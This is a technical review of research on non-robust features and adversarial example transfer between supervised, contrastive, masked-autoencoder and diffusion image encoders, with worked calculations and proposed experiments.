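In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) used a different method to look for non-robust features in SimCLR, two years before Li and colleagues. They trained the encoder on natural images, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its output. For each training image, they drew a random target class and changed the image in small steps until the classifier predicted that class. This usually took only a few steps of 0.01 per pixel value. They then replaced the linear classifier with a new one, trained on the altered images with the target labels, and tested it on natural images.

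The new classifier averaged 56.7% over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Classifiers trained on natural images averaged 75.9% on the same datasets, but that average also includes a second contrastive method, MoCo-v2. The ratio of the two averages is about 0.75, far above the 0.433 and 0.074 that Li and colleagues found for SimCLR.

The difference comes largely from what the encoder had to learn. In Robinson and colleagues' experiment, the encoder had already learned its features from natural photographs, and only the last layer was trained on the altered ones. An encoder trained on photographs of real dogs can respond to faint dog patterns, whether or not it could have learned those patterns from pictures of cats.

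However, the score of 56.7% is weak evidence that those patterns are useful. Each image's new label was the first linear classifier's prediction. A second linear classifier trained on the same encoder's output can match those labels by copying the first, which worked well on natural images. This is a very simple form of Wallace's distillation. The random target classes also allow robust features to leak, as in D_rand.

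Robinson and colleagues give a reason why SimCLR might miss the patterns when it is trained only on altered images. They analysed an idealised contrastive loss, with unlimited comparison images and features spread evenly over their possible values. They proved that, for any given feature, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it captures or ignores that feature, so minimising the loss doesn't determine whether the encoder keeps it.

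They also trained SimCLR on photographs from STL-10 with nine copies of a handwritten digit pasted over each one. Among seven encoders, those with a lower contrastive loss tended to recognize the digits better and the objects in the photographs worse. The outcome depended on the constant τ in SimCLR's loss. At high values, the encoders represented the objects worse than before training. Lower values improved the representation of the objects but worsened that of the digits.

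The altered cat images in the non-robust data also contain two signals, the cat and the added dog patterns, and SimCLR can match two crops of one image using the cat alone. The comparison is loose because the dog patterns, unlike the digits, are not plainly visible. But it suggests that the contrastive score of 0.433 may depend on τ, for which Li and colleagues list no value. If lowering τ raised the score substantially, the low usefulness would be a property of one SimCLR configuration rather than of contrastive learning in general.

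### Later studies of self-supervised and diffusion encoders

Several later papers have tested parts of Li and colleagues' findings. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, from January 2026, cites their work and repeats the 2019 experiment on D_NR. Supervised ResNets trained on its version of D_NR again did well on natural images and were about as vulnerable as a network trained normally. This supports the supervised column of Li and colleagues' table but leaves the other three untested.

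*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) examines diffusion encoders trained on natural images. It discusses a 2025 study by Yagoda and colleagues, who put a classification head on a frozen diffusion encoder and reported 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Part of that apparent robustness came from the random noise the encoder adds to its input, which makes gradients unreliable for an attacker. When the attack averaged over many draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 17.3%. The paper also tested a linear probe on a newer diffusion model with the noise held fixed, and concluded that such features still need robust training to be competitive. Diffusion encoders therefore learn non-robust features from natural images, even if they gain less than a supervised network does from non-robust features supplied by another model.

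*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) tests attacks on more recent encoders, DINO and DINOv2, which learn by making a network's outputs for different crops of an image agree with those of a slowly changing copy of itself. The attacks target the encoder's output and three tasks: classification, dividing an image into labelled regions, and estimating depth. The researchers also tried SimCLR, but found its representations too poor for the last two tasks. Li and colleagues treat SimCLR as a representative of contrastive learning because it classifies well, but an encoder that works for more tasks might also retain more of what is in an altered image.

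Like the diffusion paper, the benchmark measures how encoders trained on natural images respond to attacks, not how much an encoder learns from non-robust data. Repeating the main experiment with DINOv2, or with CLIP, which learns by matching images to their captions, would require altering every image in the encoder's training set with 1,000 or more gradient steps. That is manageable for the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 but not for collections gathered from the web.

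The reverse test would take much less computation. An experimenter could use a pretrained DINOv2 or CLIP encoder as the source model, match its activations on CIFAR-10 images within the usual limit, and train small supervised and contrastive networks on the result. Both encoders work well on a wide range of photographs, so their non-robust features are less likely to be quirks of a small dataset. If a supervised ResNet-18 learned as little from these features as it did from those of Li and colleagues' contrastive source, the case for paradigm-specific features would be considerably stronger.

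## What a failed linear probe shows

Li and colleagues take the low self-supervised scores, 0.307 to 0.512 on CIFAR-10, as evidence that non-robust features are of little use outside supervised learning. But the scores could also be low because a self-supervised encoder, unlike a supervised network, learns its features without labels. Labels are used only to train the probe, after the encoder is frozen. By then the encoder may have discarded the faint dog pattern, even if that pattern predicts real dogs well.

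Li and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, and nobody appears to have published a test of it. The case for it rests on the settings they report and on arithmetic.

### How small the signal is

Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the largest allowed change of 0.5 comes to 2.3 grey levels out of 255 per value. The mean squared change is then

$$\frac{0.5^2}{3072}\approx 0.00008 .$$

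CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so their variance is about 0.0625, and the perturbation is about 0.13% of that. Robinson and colleagues normalise the same images with standard deviations near 0.20, which would raise the share to 0.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the share is roughly 0.03% because the same budget is spread over four times as many values.

The small share matters little in supervised learning. The visible content is unrelated to the labels, so a network that uses only that content can do no better on new altered images than give each class a probability of 10%, which results in a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. To get a lower loss, the network has to use the perturbation.

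For a masked autoencoder the proportions are reversed. Suppose its reconstruction accounts for 90% of the variance in the hidden patches. The remaining squared error is 0.00625 per value, 77 times the whole perturbation. Even at 99%, the remaining error is almost eight times the perturbation. Learning to predict the dog pattern in the hidden patches would lower the loss very little, while reconstructing the cat's fur better could lower it much more. The toy autoencoder discarded its small but informative number for the same reason.

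Faint detail affects the diffusion loss differently, because the network predicts noise that has been rescaled to a variance of 1. A network that represented everything in the clean picture except the perturbation would have an error of about 0.00008/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise per pixel value. For σ = 0.02, about five grey levels, the error is 0.2, a fifth of what a network would get by predicting no noise. For σ = 0.1 it is only 0.008. Representing faint patterns can therefore noticeably reduce the loss at steps with little noise, which may be why the diffusion model had the highest self-supervised score on CIFAR-10.

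SimCLR doesn't reconstruct pixels, but its random transformations can damage a faint pattern. For example, if a perturbation raises red by two grey levels and lowers green by one, converting the image to greyscale with the usual weights (0.299 for red and 0.587 for green) leaves a change of 0.01 levels, so the pattern is gone. Enlarging a small crop also smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels. When Robinson and colleagues trained SimCLR on images in which colour was one of the features to be learned, they removed greyscaling and colour changes to avoid corrupting that feature.

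Other evidence suggests that augmentation doesn't erase most perturbations. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, nearly all ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label after random crops and colour changes. Li and colleagues' supervised network scored 0.914 even though it was trained with augmentation. SimCLR's crops are usually more severe than those in supervised training, so some loss is likely. But the bigger obstacle is probably that SimCLR can match two crops by the cat alone, without using the perturbation.

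### What the probe measures

A contrastive encoder trained on these pictures should be much like one trained on natural CIFAR-10, since the pictures differ from ordinary photographs by a couple of grey levels. It would represent an altered cat as a cat. If so, the score of 0.433 measures how well a probe can learn to call some cats "dog" from whatever trace the perturbation leaves in an otherwise normal encoder's output, and doesn't show that training on non-robust data produced a bad encoder.

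Under Li and colleagues' formal definition, which uses the best probe for natural images, the same encoder would probably do nearly as well as after natural training. But that high score would come from the visible content and give no information about the faint patterns. Their experiments avoid this problem by training the probe on the altered labels, but the result then depends on how strongly the encoder responds to the perturbation.

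A simplified calculation shows how weak that response can be before a probe fails. Suppose there are only two labels, and the encoder outputs 512 uncorrelated numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the starting photographs. The perturbation shifts this output by s along some direction, one way for "dog" and the other way for "cat". A simple probe can estimate the direction by averaging the outputs of N altered images, with the sign reversed for those labelled "cat". The visible content averages out only partly, and it leaves random error of length √(512/N), about 0.10 for 50,000 images. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is then roughly

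$$\cos\theta=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+512/N}} .$$

For s = 0.1 the cosine is 0.70, and for s = 0.02 it is 0.19. If natural dogs and cats lie two standard deviations on either side of the boundary along the true direction, the estimated probe would classify 92% of them correctly in the first case and 65% in the second. On altered images, even a probe that matched the true direction exactly would be right only 54% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second, because the perturbation is small compared with the variation among photographs.

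The calculation partly supports Li and colleagues. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is enough for the probe to learn a good deal about natural images, so if a probe fails badly, either the encoder has almost lost the pattern or the pattern moves the output in a direction unrelated to real dogs. Only the second suggests that the pattern is a quirk. Li and colleagues report accuracy on natural images alone, which can't distinguish the two. Accuracy on held-out altered images would help, because a probe that did well on those and badly on natural images would have learned a quirk.

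Details of the readout may also have lowered the scores. For the diffusion model, the probe received each activation averaged over all positions in the picture, so a pattern that raised an activation on the left and lowered it on the right would cancel out. For the masked autoencoder, Li and colleagues seem to have still been hiding random patches when they tested the encoder, since they mention "randomness induced in the encoding process" when they explain their choice of attack. If they hid 75% of each picture, the visible part would contain on average a quarter of the squared change, so its length would be about 0.25 instead of 0.5. Dividing by the accuracy after natural training only partly corrects for this, because a quarter of the patches is often enough to recognise a dog but may not be enough to detect a faint pattern.

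### What contrastive encoders retain

Robinson and colleagues' experiment bears directly on whether contrastive encoders hold any non-robust features. They took encoders trained on natural images and trained a linear classifier on the encoders' output for perturbed images. The classifier averaged 56.7% accuracy on natural images.

The perturbations were small, though larger than Li and colleagues'. Each attack step changed every pixel value by 0.01. On CIFAR-10, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, one such step has an ℓ2 length of 0.55, slightly over the budget of 0.5, and three steps in the same direction reach 1.66. An encoder trained without labels still responded to these changes strongly enough for a linear classifier to detect them.

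The 56.7% figure is good evidence that contrastive encoders contain fragile directions that a classifier relies on. It is weaker evidence that these directions are informative by themselves, because distillation and the kind of leak Goh found could both have raised the figure.

The two experiments trained their encoders on different data, but that difference may matter less than it seems, because Li and colleagues' altered pictures are so close to natural ones. Robinson and colleagues also made their perturbations by attacking the same encoder they then probed, whereas Li and colleagues used perturbations made for a supervised network. This difference in source could explain most of the gap between 56.7% and the estimated 34% for Li and colleagues' SimCLR on CIFAR-10, which would fit the view that the patterns are specific to a learning paradigm.

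Robinson and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off with Trifeature as with their pasted digits. Each Trifeature image is 128 by 128 pixels and has one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Across 33 SimCLR encoders, a lower contrastive loss went with fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture, though neither shape nor texture is faint or fragile. The encoders represented shape poorly because they could tell the images apart by colour without it. Their errors don't show that shape is a shortcut of supervised learning.

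Their theory describes how to change this. They prove, in an idealised setting, that if all the images being compared share the same value of some feature, an encoder that minimises the contrastive loss must ignore that feature. If every image in a batch is a circle, for instance, shape can't distinguish them, and the encoder has to use colour or texture. In Li and colleagues' batches the visible content varied freely, so the encoder could tell the images apart by that content alone.

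Robinson and colleagues then tried to make encoders learn more features at once. Their method, implicit feature modification, lowers the measured similarity of matching views by a fixed amount and raises that of non-matching ones, so the encoder has to separate images by a wider margin. On Trifeature, it improved the readout of all three features at every value of τ they tried. On natural images, it improved the representation of robust features, which they measured by training a classifier on the perturbed images with their original labels. The score for non-robust features hardly changed, at 55.5% compared with 56.7%, so a harder contrastive task doesn't necessarily make an encoder learn more faint patterns. Robinson and colleagues note that their method changes the encoded vectors rather than the pixels, so it isn't well suited to pixel-level features.

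### What late labels can't explain

Late labels are not the whole explanation. If they were, supervised learners should have done best whichever model supplied the perturbations, since they always have the labels while their features form. But on photographs altered with Li and colleagues' self-supervised source models, supervised networks never exceeded 22.18% accuracy, and learners of the same kind as the source always did better.

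Neither the signal's size nor the crops explain this, because a supervised network with similar augmentation learned well from supervised perturbations. Li and colleagues don't rule out a looser limit on these perturbations, which would make the self-supervised learners' success less surprising and the supervised learners' failure more surprising.

The patterns that one kind of model supplies do seem hard for some other kinds to use. Self-supervised encoders may have an advantage here, because they learn general visual features from the photographs before the probe trains, while a supervised network has to learn everything from labels that don't match what the pictures show. But if that advantage were enough, a contrastive encoder should also have learned from masked and diffusion perturbations, and it did no better than guessing on altered photographs.

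The supervised networks may still have learned patterns that predicted the altered labels, and failed only on natural photographs. Those patterns would then be quirks of the source model, in the sense that Engstrom and colleagues described. Testing the networks on held-out altered images would reveal this. If they failed on those images too, they would not have learned the patterns.

Late labels and paradigm-specific patterns could both have contributed to the low scores in the main experiment. The results from self-supervised sources support a role for paradigm-specific patterns but do not measure how much late labels contributed.

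### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train a supervised network that also learns its features without the altered labels, which match the perturbations. An experimenter would train the network on the non-robust pictures with labels for their visible content, such as "cat" for an altered picture of a cat, then freeze it and train a probe with the altered labels.

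| Experiment | Expected if late labels are the main cause | Expected if the patterns are specific to supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised encoder trained on visible-content labels, then probed with the altered labels | score falls towards the self-supervised ones | score stays well above them |
| Contrastive encoder trained on natural images, frozen, then probed on the non-robust data | score rises well above 0.433 | score stays low |
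| Larger budgets for the perturbations | self-supervised scores catch up | a large gap remains |
| Contrastive batches that alter one photograph towards many targets | score rises | score stays low |

The frozen contrastive encoder would take the least compute to test. PKU-ML provides a SimCLR encoder for the experiments on attack transfer, along with the altered datasets. If that encoder was trained on natural images, only a linear layer still needs training. A low score would then be more informative than the published one, because natural photographs of dogs also contain any faint patterns that dogs have, so the encoder would have had a fair chance to learn those patterns.

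The signal's share of the variance grows with the square of the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, it is about 0.5% at a budget of 1, 2% at 2, and 8% at 4. At some point the perturbation starts to change what the images visibly show, and a higher score would no longer be evidence about non-robust features. Repeating the control with an adversarially trained source model at each budget would show where that happens.

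Making each batch from one photograph would apply Robinson and colleagues' theorem. If 512 copies of the same cat photograph differ only in their perturbations, the encoder would have to represent the perturbations to tell the copies apart. A probe could then test whether what the encoder learned helps recognize real dogs. At 512 copies each, 98 photographs would be enough for a training set as large as CIFAR-10's.

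A probe trained on the altered pictures with labels for their visible content would test whether the encoder had trained normally, which both explanations assume, though it would not show which explanation is right. If SimCLR reached about 78.51%, the accuracy Li and colleagues report for a contrastive classifier on natural images, the encoder would be normal. A much lower accuracy would mean that training had gone wrong, and the published scores would then be weak evidence about non-robust features.

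Full fine-tuning also updates the encoder's weights on the labelled images. This makes the last stage supervised learning, so both explanations predict a high score, and getting one does not help decide between them. Çağatan and colleagues preferred frozen encoders in their benchmark because these allow a fairer comparison of training objectives. They also found that fine-tuning considerably narrowed the robustness gap between self-supervised and supervised models on other image datasets, which suggests that labelled training changes which features an encoder uses.

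Fine-tuning would be most informative for the masked autoencoder, whose low score of 0.307 may reflect its transformer architecture. If the transformer learned well from the non-robust images when fine-tuned on the labels, its architecture couldn't be the reason for the low score. Training a second transformer from random weights on the same labels would show whether the masked pretraining had helped or hurt.

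## Whether adversarial examples carry over between paradigms

In the experiments on non-robust training data, a self-supervised encoder had to learn faint dog patterns from pictures of cats, without labels. Li and colleagues also ran a test in which every encoder trained on natural photographs, where any faint dog patterns appear on dogs. They made adversarial examples for a model from one paradigm and checked whether the same images fooled models from the others. If a supervised network and a contrastive encoder rely on the same non-robust features, an adversarial cat image that the supervised network classifies as a dog should often fool the contrastive encoder too.

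Ilyas and colleagues had explained transfer between supervised classifiers by the non-robust features they share. Li and colleagues reasoned that if these features are useful only within one paradigm, adversarial examples should transfer only within that paradigm. Transfer results are not conclusive, however, because an attack can transfer by changing robust features, or fail to transfer because it exploited a quirk of a single network, as Nakkiran's did.

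### The transfer matrix

Li and colleagues put a linear classifier on top of each encoder and attacked the two together using the ordinary classification loss. Every attack was therefore meant to cause a wrong class prediction, regardless of how the encoder had been trained. They tested the contrastive, masked and diffusion encoders along with three supervised networks (a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3), and measured each model's accuracy on the adversarial examples made for each of the others.

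Examples transferred well among the three supervised networks and poorly between paradigms. Li and colleagues stress that transfer was poor even between the supervised and contrastive models, which they say shared the ResNet-50 architecture. They conclude that the paradigm influences transfer much more than the architecture does. (Their appendix lists the contrastive encoder as a ResNet-18, but the two networks are similar enough that this probably matters little.)

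The comparison's design favours this conclusion in several ways. All three supervised networks are convolutional, so architecture varies only modestly within supervised learning. The masked autoencoder is a transformer and the diffusion model is a U-Net, so their results mix a change of objective with a larger change of architecture. Both also encode images with some randomness, which makes an attacker's gradients less reliable. Only the supervised and contrastive models can be compared cleanly, and there is just one contrastive encoder, so the matrix can't show whether contrastive models share fragile patterns with each other.

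The contrastive encoder may also have been weak. Li and colleagues report 78.51% accuracy for a contrastive classifier on natural CIFAR-10 images, well below the 91.8% that *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) reports for SimCLR with a ResNet-18. An encoder that misses much of what separates cats from dogs will probably also miss some of the faint patterns that a good classifier uses. If the encoder in the matrix was equally weak, some of the poor transfer may be due to how well it was trained rather than to its objective.

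### Two losses on one network

Li and colleagues also tested transfer between the losses. They attacked two ResNet-18s, one supervised and one contrastive, with either the classification loss or the contrastive loss, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. The supervised network had no projector, so they trained one on top of its frozen encoder. They recorded both losses during each attack. Raising one loss had only a limited effect on the other, which they interpreted as poor transfer between paradigms.

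But both losses were computed from the same encoder, so differences between the features two networks learned can't explain why an attack on the contrastive loss barely affects the classification loss. The attack may have changed the encoder's output in directions that the classifier ignores.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the contrastive attack one at a time, and the results support this reading. The table gives classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 after each attack.

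| What the attack maximises | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| no attack | 78.51% |
| contrastive loss, with projector and augmentation | 70.31% |
| contrastive loss, with projector only | 70.21% |
| contrastive loss, with augmentation only | 71.09% |
| contrastive loss, with neither | 59.76% |
| distance between the encoder's outputs (alignment loss) | 33.20% |
| classification loss | 0.78% |

Every figure matches a whole number of images out of 1,024, truncated to two decimal places, so the test probably used 1,024 images. The standard error at 70% accuracy would then be about 1.4 points, so the differences between 70.31%, 70.21% and 71.09% are within sampling error. Removing only the projector or only the augmentation didn't strengthen the attack, but removing both lowered accuracy by another ten points.

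The alignment loss made a much larger difference. For a natural image x and its altered version x′, the attack looks for

$$x_{adv}=\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\;\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2,$$

where f is the encoder. It pushes the output as far as possible from where it started, in any direction. Without using a single label, this attack removed 45 of the 78 points of accuracy that the classification loss removed. The full contrastive loss removed only 8.

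Li and colleagues interpret the trend as a gradual closing of the gap between paradigms, so they concede that the distinction isn't absolute. This fits the removal of the projector and the heavy augmentation, since supervised training normally uses neither. It doesn't fit the alignment loss, which uses no classes and doesn't compare different images, so it is no closer to supervised learning than the contrastive loss is. A simpler explanation is that the alignment loss makes a better attack on the encoder.

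The remaining difference, between 33.20% and 0.78%, has a similar explanation. A ResNet-18 encoder outputs a vector of 512 numbers, and the boundary between "cat" and "dog" depends on one direction in that space. A shift in a random direction typically has only 1/√512, or about 4%, of its length along the direction that matters. An attacker can use the classification loss to find that direction, whereas the alignment loss only rewards moving far. The unattacked accuracy suggests that the classifier in the ablation was the contrastive encoder with a linear layer. If all the attacks were on this one classifier, its features were the same throughout, and the choice of loss alone moved its accuracy from 70.31% to 0.78%.

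Weak transfer from a contrastive attack is therefore poor evidence that supervised and contrastive models use different features. The matrix is better evidence for Li and colleagues' view because every attack in it used the classification loss. Other researchers have made comparable measurements on larger photographs.

### Transfer between transformers on ImageNet

Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, compared four ImageNet models: two vision transformers trained with the self-supervised method DINO, a supervised transformer the same size as the larger DINO model, and a supervised ResNet-50. They made adversarial examples with PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 0.03 of the full range. The table gives each model's accuracy on the examples made for the others.

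| Examples made for | Small DINO transformer | Base DINO transformer | Base supervised transformer | Supervised ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (natural images) | 76.8% | 77.9% | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| Small DINO transformer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| Base DINO transformer | 5.2% | 0.0% | 31.4% | 48.5% |
| Base supervised transformer | 47.1% | 47.8% | 0.8% | 59.7% |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 65.2% | 68.4% | 74.9% | 0.1% |

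Adversarial examples transferred a good deal between paradigms when the architecture stayed the same. Examples made for the base DINO transformer lowered the supervised transformer's accuracy from 80.2% to 31.4%, a relative loss of 61%. In the other direction, the relative loss was 39%. Transfer was much weaker between supervised models with different architectures. The supervised transformer's examples lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 21% in relative terms, and the ResNet-50's examples lowered the supervised transformer's accuracy by only 7%.

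Rando and colleagues found that adversarial examples from the base DINO transformer reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy by 36%, compared with 21% for examples from the supervised transformer. This is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. If fragile patterns were specific to a paradigm, the supervised transformer's examples should have fooled the ResNet-50 more often, since DINO differs from the ResNet-50 in both architecture and objective. Rando and colleagues conclude that self-supervision increases transfer between transformers and convolutional networks in both directions.

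The paradigm still mattered. Adversarial examples transferred between the two DINO models with losses of 84% and 93%, well above the losses between models from different paradigms. The table includes only one supervised transformer, so it is unclear whether examples would transfer as well between two of them. Rando and colleagues also describe the base models as "fine-tuned" for ImageNet classification. If fine-tuning changed the DINO encoder's weights and not only the final layer, training on labels could have brought the encoder closer to the supervised transformer.

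Weak transfer between supervised architectures also occurs in other models. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) compared a large vision transformer with a large convolutional network (Big Transfer). The transformer misclassified only 5.7% of the convolutional network's adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 11.8% on ImageNet. The convolutional network misclassified 42.5% and 34.3% of the transformer's.

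A much larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) used transfer to measure how similar two models are. For each pair, the researchers took the images that both models classify correctly, attacked each model with PGD at 8/255, and counted how often the resulting examples fooled the other. The similarity score is the natural logarithm of the average percentage over the two directions, so its maximum is ln 100, about 4.6.

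| Models compared | ResNet-50 score | ViT-S score |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, different random starting weights | 4.23 | 4.21 |
| Same architecture, different optimisation settings | 4.05 | 4.22 |
| Same architecture, different training methods | 3.27 | 3.44 |
| 69 different architectures | 2.73 | 2.73 |

For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, the scores convert back from logarithms to typical transfer rates of about 67% between models with different starting weights and 31% between models trained with different methods. Pairs of different architectures averaged about 15%, so changing the architecture reduced transfer more than changing the training method did.

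The training methods include more than changes of paradigm. Of the seven ViT-S models, four trained with labels and three with self-supervised methods: MoCo v3, a masked autoencoder and BYOL, which resembles DINO. That gives 21 pairs, of which 12 join a supervised model to a self-supervised one. Hwang and colleagues report only the overall average, but it sets a rough limit on how low the scores of those 12 pairs can be. Suppose the other nine pairs were as similar as models that differ only in their starting weights, with a score of 4.21. The 12 mixed pairs would then have to average

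$$\frac{21\times 3.44-9\times 4.21}{12}\approx 2.86,$$

or a transfer rate of about 17%. This is still slightly above the average for different architectures. The nine pairs were probably less similar than that, since they too differ in their training methods, and the mixed pairs would then score higher. The estimate has the same weakness as the DINO comparison, because Hwang and colleagues don't state whether they fine-tuned the self-supervised encoders on labels.

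Several differences could explain why Li and colleagues got the opposite result. Their supervised architectures were all convolutional, so they never tested the switch from convolutional network to transformer, which reduced transfer most on ImageNet. The DINO transformers were nearly as accurate as the supervised one, whereas Li and colleagues' contrastive encoder may have been far less accurate than a supervised network. The attacks on ImageNet were about twice as large as the 4/255 that Li and colleagues used elsewhere, and larger changes are more likely to alter robust features that all the models share.

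The attack algorithm is a less likely cause. Li and colleagues relied mainly on AutoAttack, which looks for any misclassification, so its examples may barely cross the attacked model's decision boundary. But Hwang and colleagues compared AutoAttack with PGD on eight of their models and found that the similarity scores from the two attacks had a correlation of 0.98. All eight were ordinary classifiers, so self-supervised encoders could behave differently.

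*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) reports that perturbations built from the features of self-supervised vision transformers can fool other models.

### Whether self-supervised encoders are less fragile

Transfer also depends on how fragile each model is. Researchers disagree about whether contrastive encoders rely less on non-robust features than supervised networks do. If they do, adversarial examples made for supervised networks will often fail to fool them, even if the two kinds of model share some patterns.

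*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) found that pretrained self-supervised models lost relatively more accuracy under attack than supervised ones. The paper's explanation, as Çağatan and colleagues summarise it, is that contrastive training spreads images evenly over the space of possible outputs. Without labels, the training also treats two photographs of dogs as unrelated and pushes them apart, which makes the encoder more sensitive to small changes.

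Çağatan and colleagues' own benchmark contradicts this, since only one of its seven self-supervised models lost a larger share of its ImageNet accuracy than the supervised model. They distinguished between attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image and universal attacks, which add the same perturbation to every image. Under universal attacks, MoCoV3 lost 38% of its accuracy and the supervised network lost 50%. A universal perturbation works only through patterns that affect many images similarly, so MoCoV3 seems to respond less to such patterns than the supervised network does.

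The spread among contrastive models was larger than the typical gap between self-supervised and supervised ones. Three successive versions of MoCo lost 71%, 52% and 46% of their accuracy over all attacks, compared with 55% for the supervised network. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the first improvement to a non-linear projector. They suggest that the second came from larger batches and a prediction head, another small network added during training. These training details matter more here than whether the model is contrastive, so a single SimCLR encoder, like the one in Li and colleagues' matrix, does not represent a whole paradigm well.

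*Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features* (Mehlman and Narayanan, 2025) also finds that features from contrastive training resist perturbations better than features from supervised training. Mehlman and Narayanan relate this to the proposal that supervised classifiers use any feature that predicts the label, however fragile. That proposal is close to what Ilyas and colleagues derived from the supervised loss.

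Greater resistance in DINO might explain why transfer between it and the supervised transformer was uneven. If a supervised network uses most of the patterns that a self-supervised network uses, plus some more fragile patterns, then attacks on the self-supervised network should transfer well to the supervised one and less well in reverse. The relative losses of 61% and 39% fit this. With a very small change of 0.001 per pixel value, the base DINO transformer also kept 73% of its accuracy, compared with 59% for the supervised one. At 0.03, however, both failed almost completely, and Rando and colleagues saw no significant difference in robustness overall. The explanation also fits poorly with the results on non-robust training data, where supervised networks learned little from a contrastive model's patterns.

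### Perturbed training data, and a cleaner transfer test

He, Zha and Katabi tested perturbations from attacks on supervised training on CIFAR-10. These cut a supervised network's accuracy to between 8.7% and 19.9% but left SimCLR's at 81.5% to 91.3%. Class-wise perturbations made for contrastive learners harmed both supervised and contrastive learning. However, *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) shows that attacks based on a supervised loss can also harm contrastive learners if the attacker computes that loss with contrastive learning's stronger augmentation.

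A cleaner test of whether adversarial examples transfer between paradigms would vary the paradigm and the architecture separately. An experimenter could train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same natural images, using a supervised objective and a contrastive objective in separate runs, and repeat every combination from several random starting points. The encoders would stay frozen after contrastive training, and all the attacks would use the classification loss through a linear layer. The repeated runs would show how much transfer to expect when neither the paradigm nor the architecture changes. Image-text training, as in CLIP, could be added as a third objective if it used the same images.

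The attacks should also target a particular class. Li et al., Rando et al., and Hwang et al. all count any wrong answer as a success, which is weaker evidence of shared patterns. If images perturbed to make a supervised network predict "dog" also made a contrastive encoder's classifier predict "dog" far more often than other wrong classes, the two models would probably be responding to some of the same dog patterns. Repeating the attack with an adversarially trained source model, under the same small perturbation budget, would show how much of that response came from robust features.
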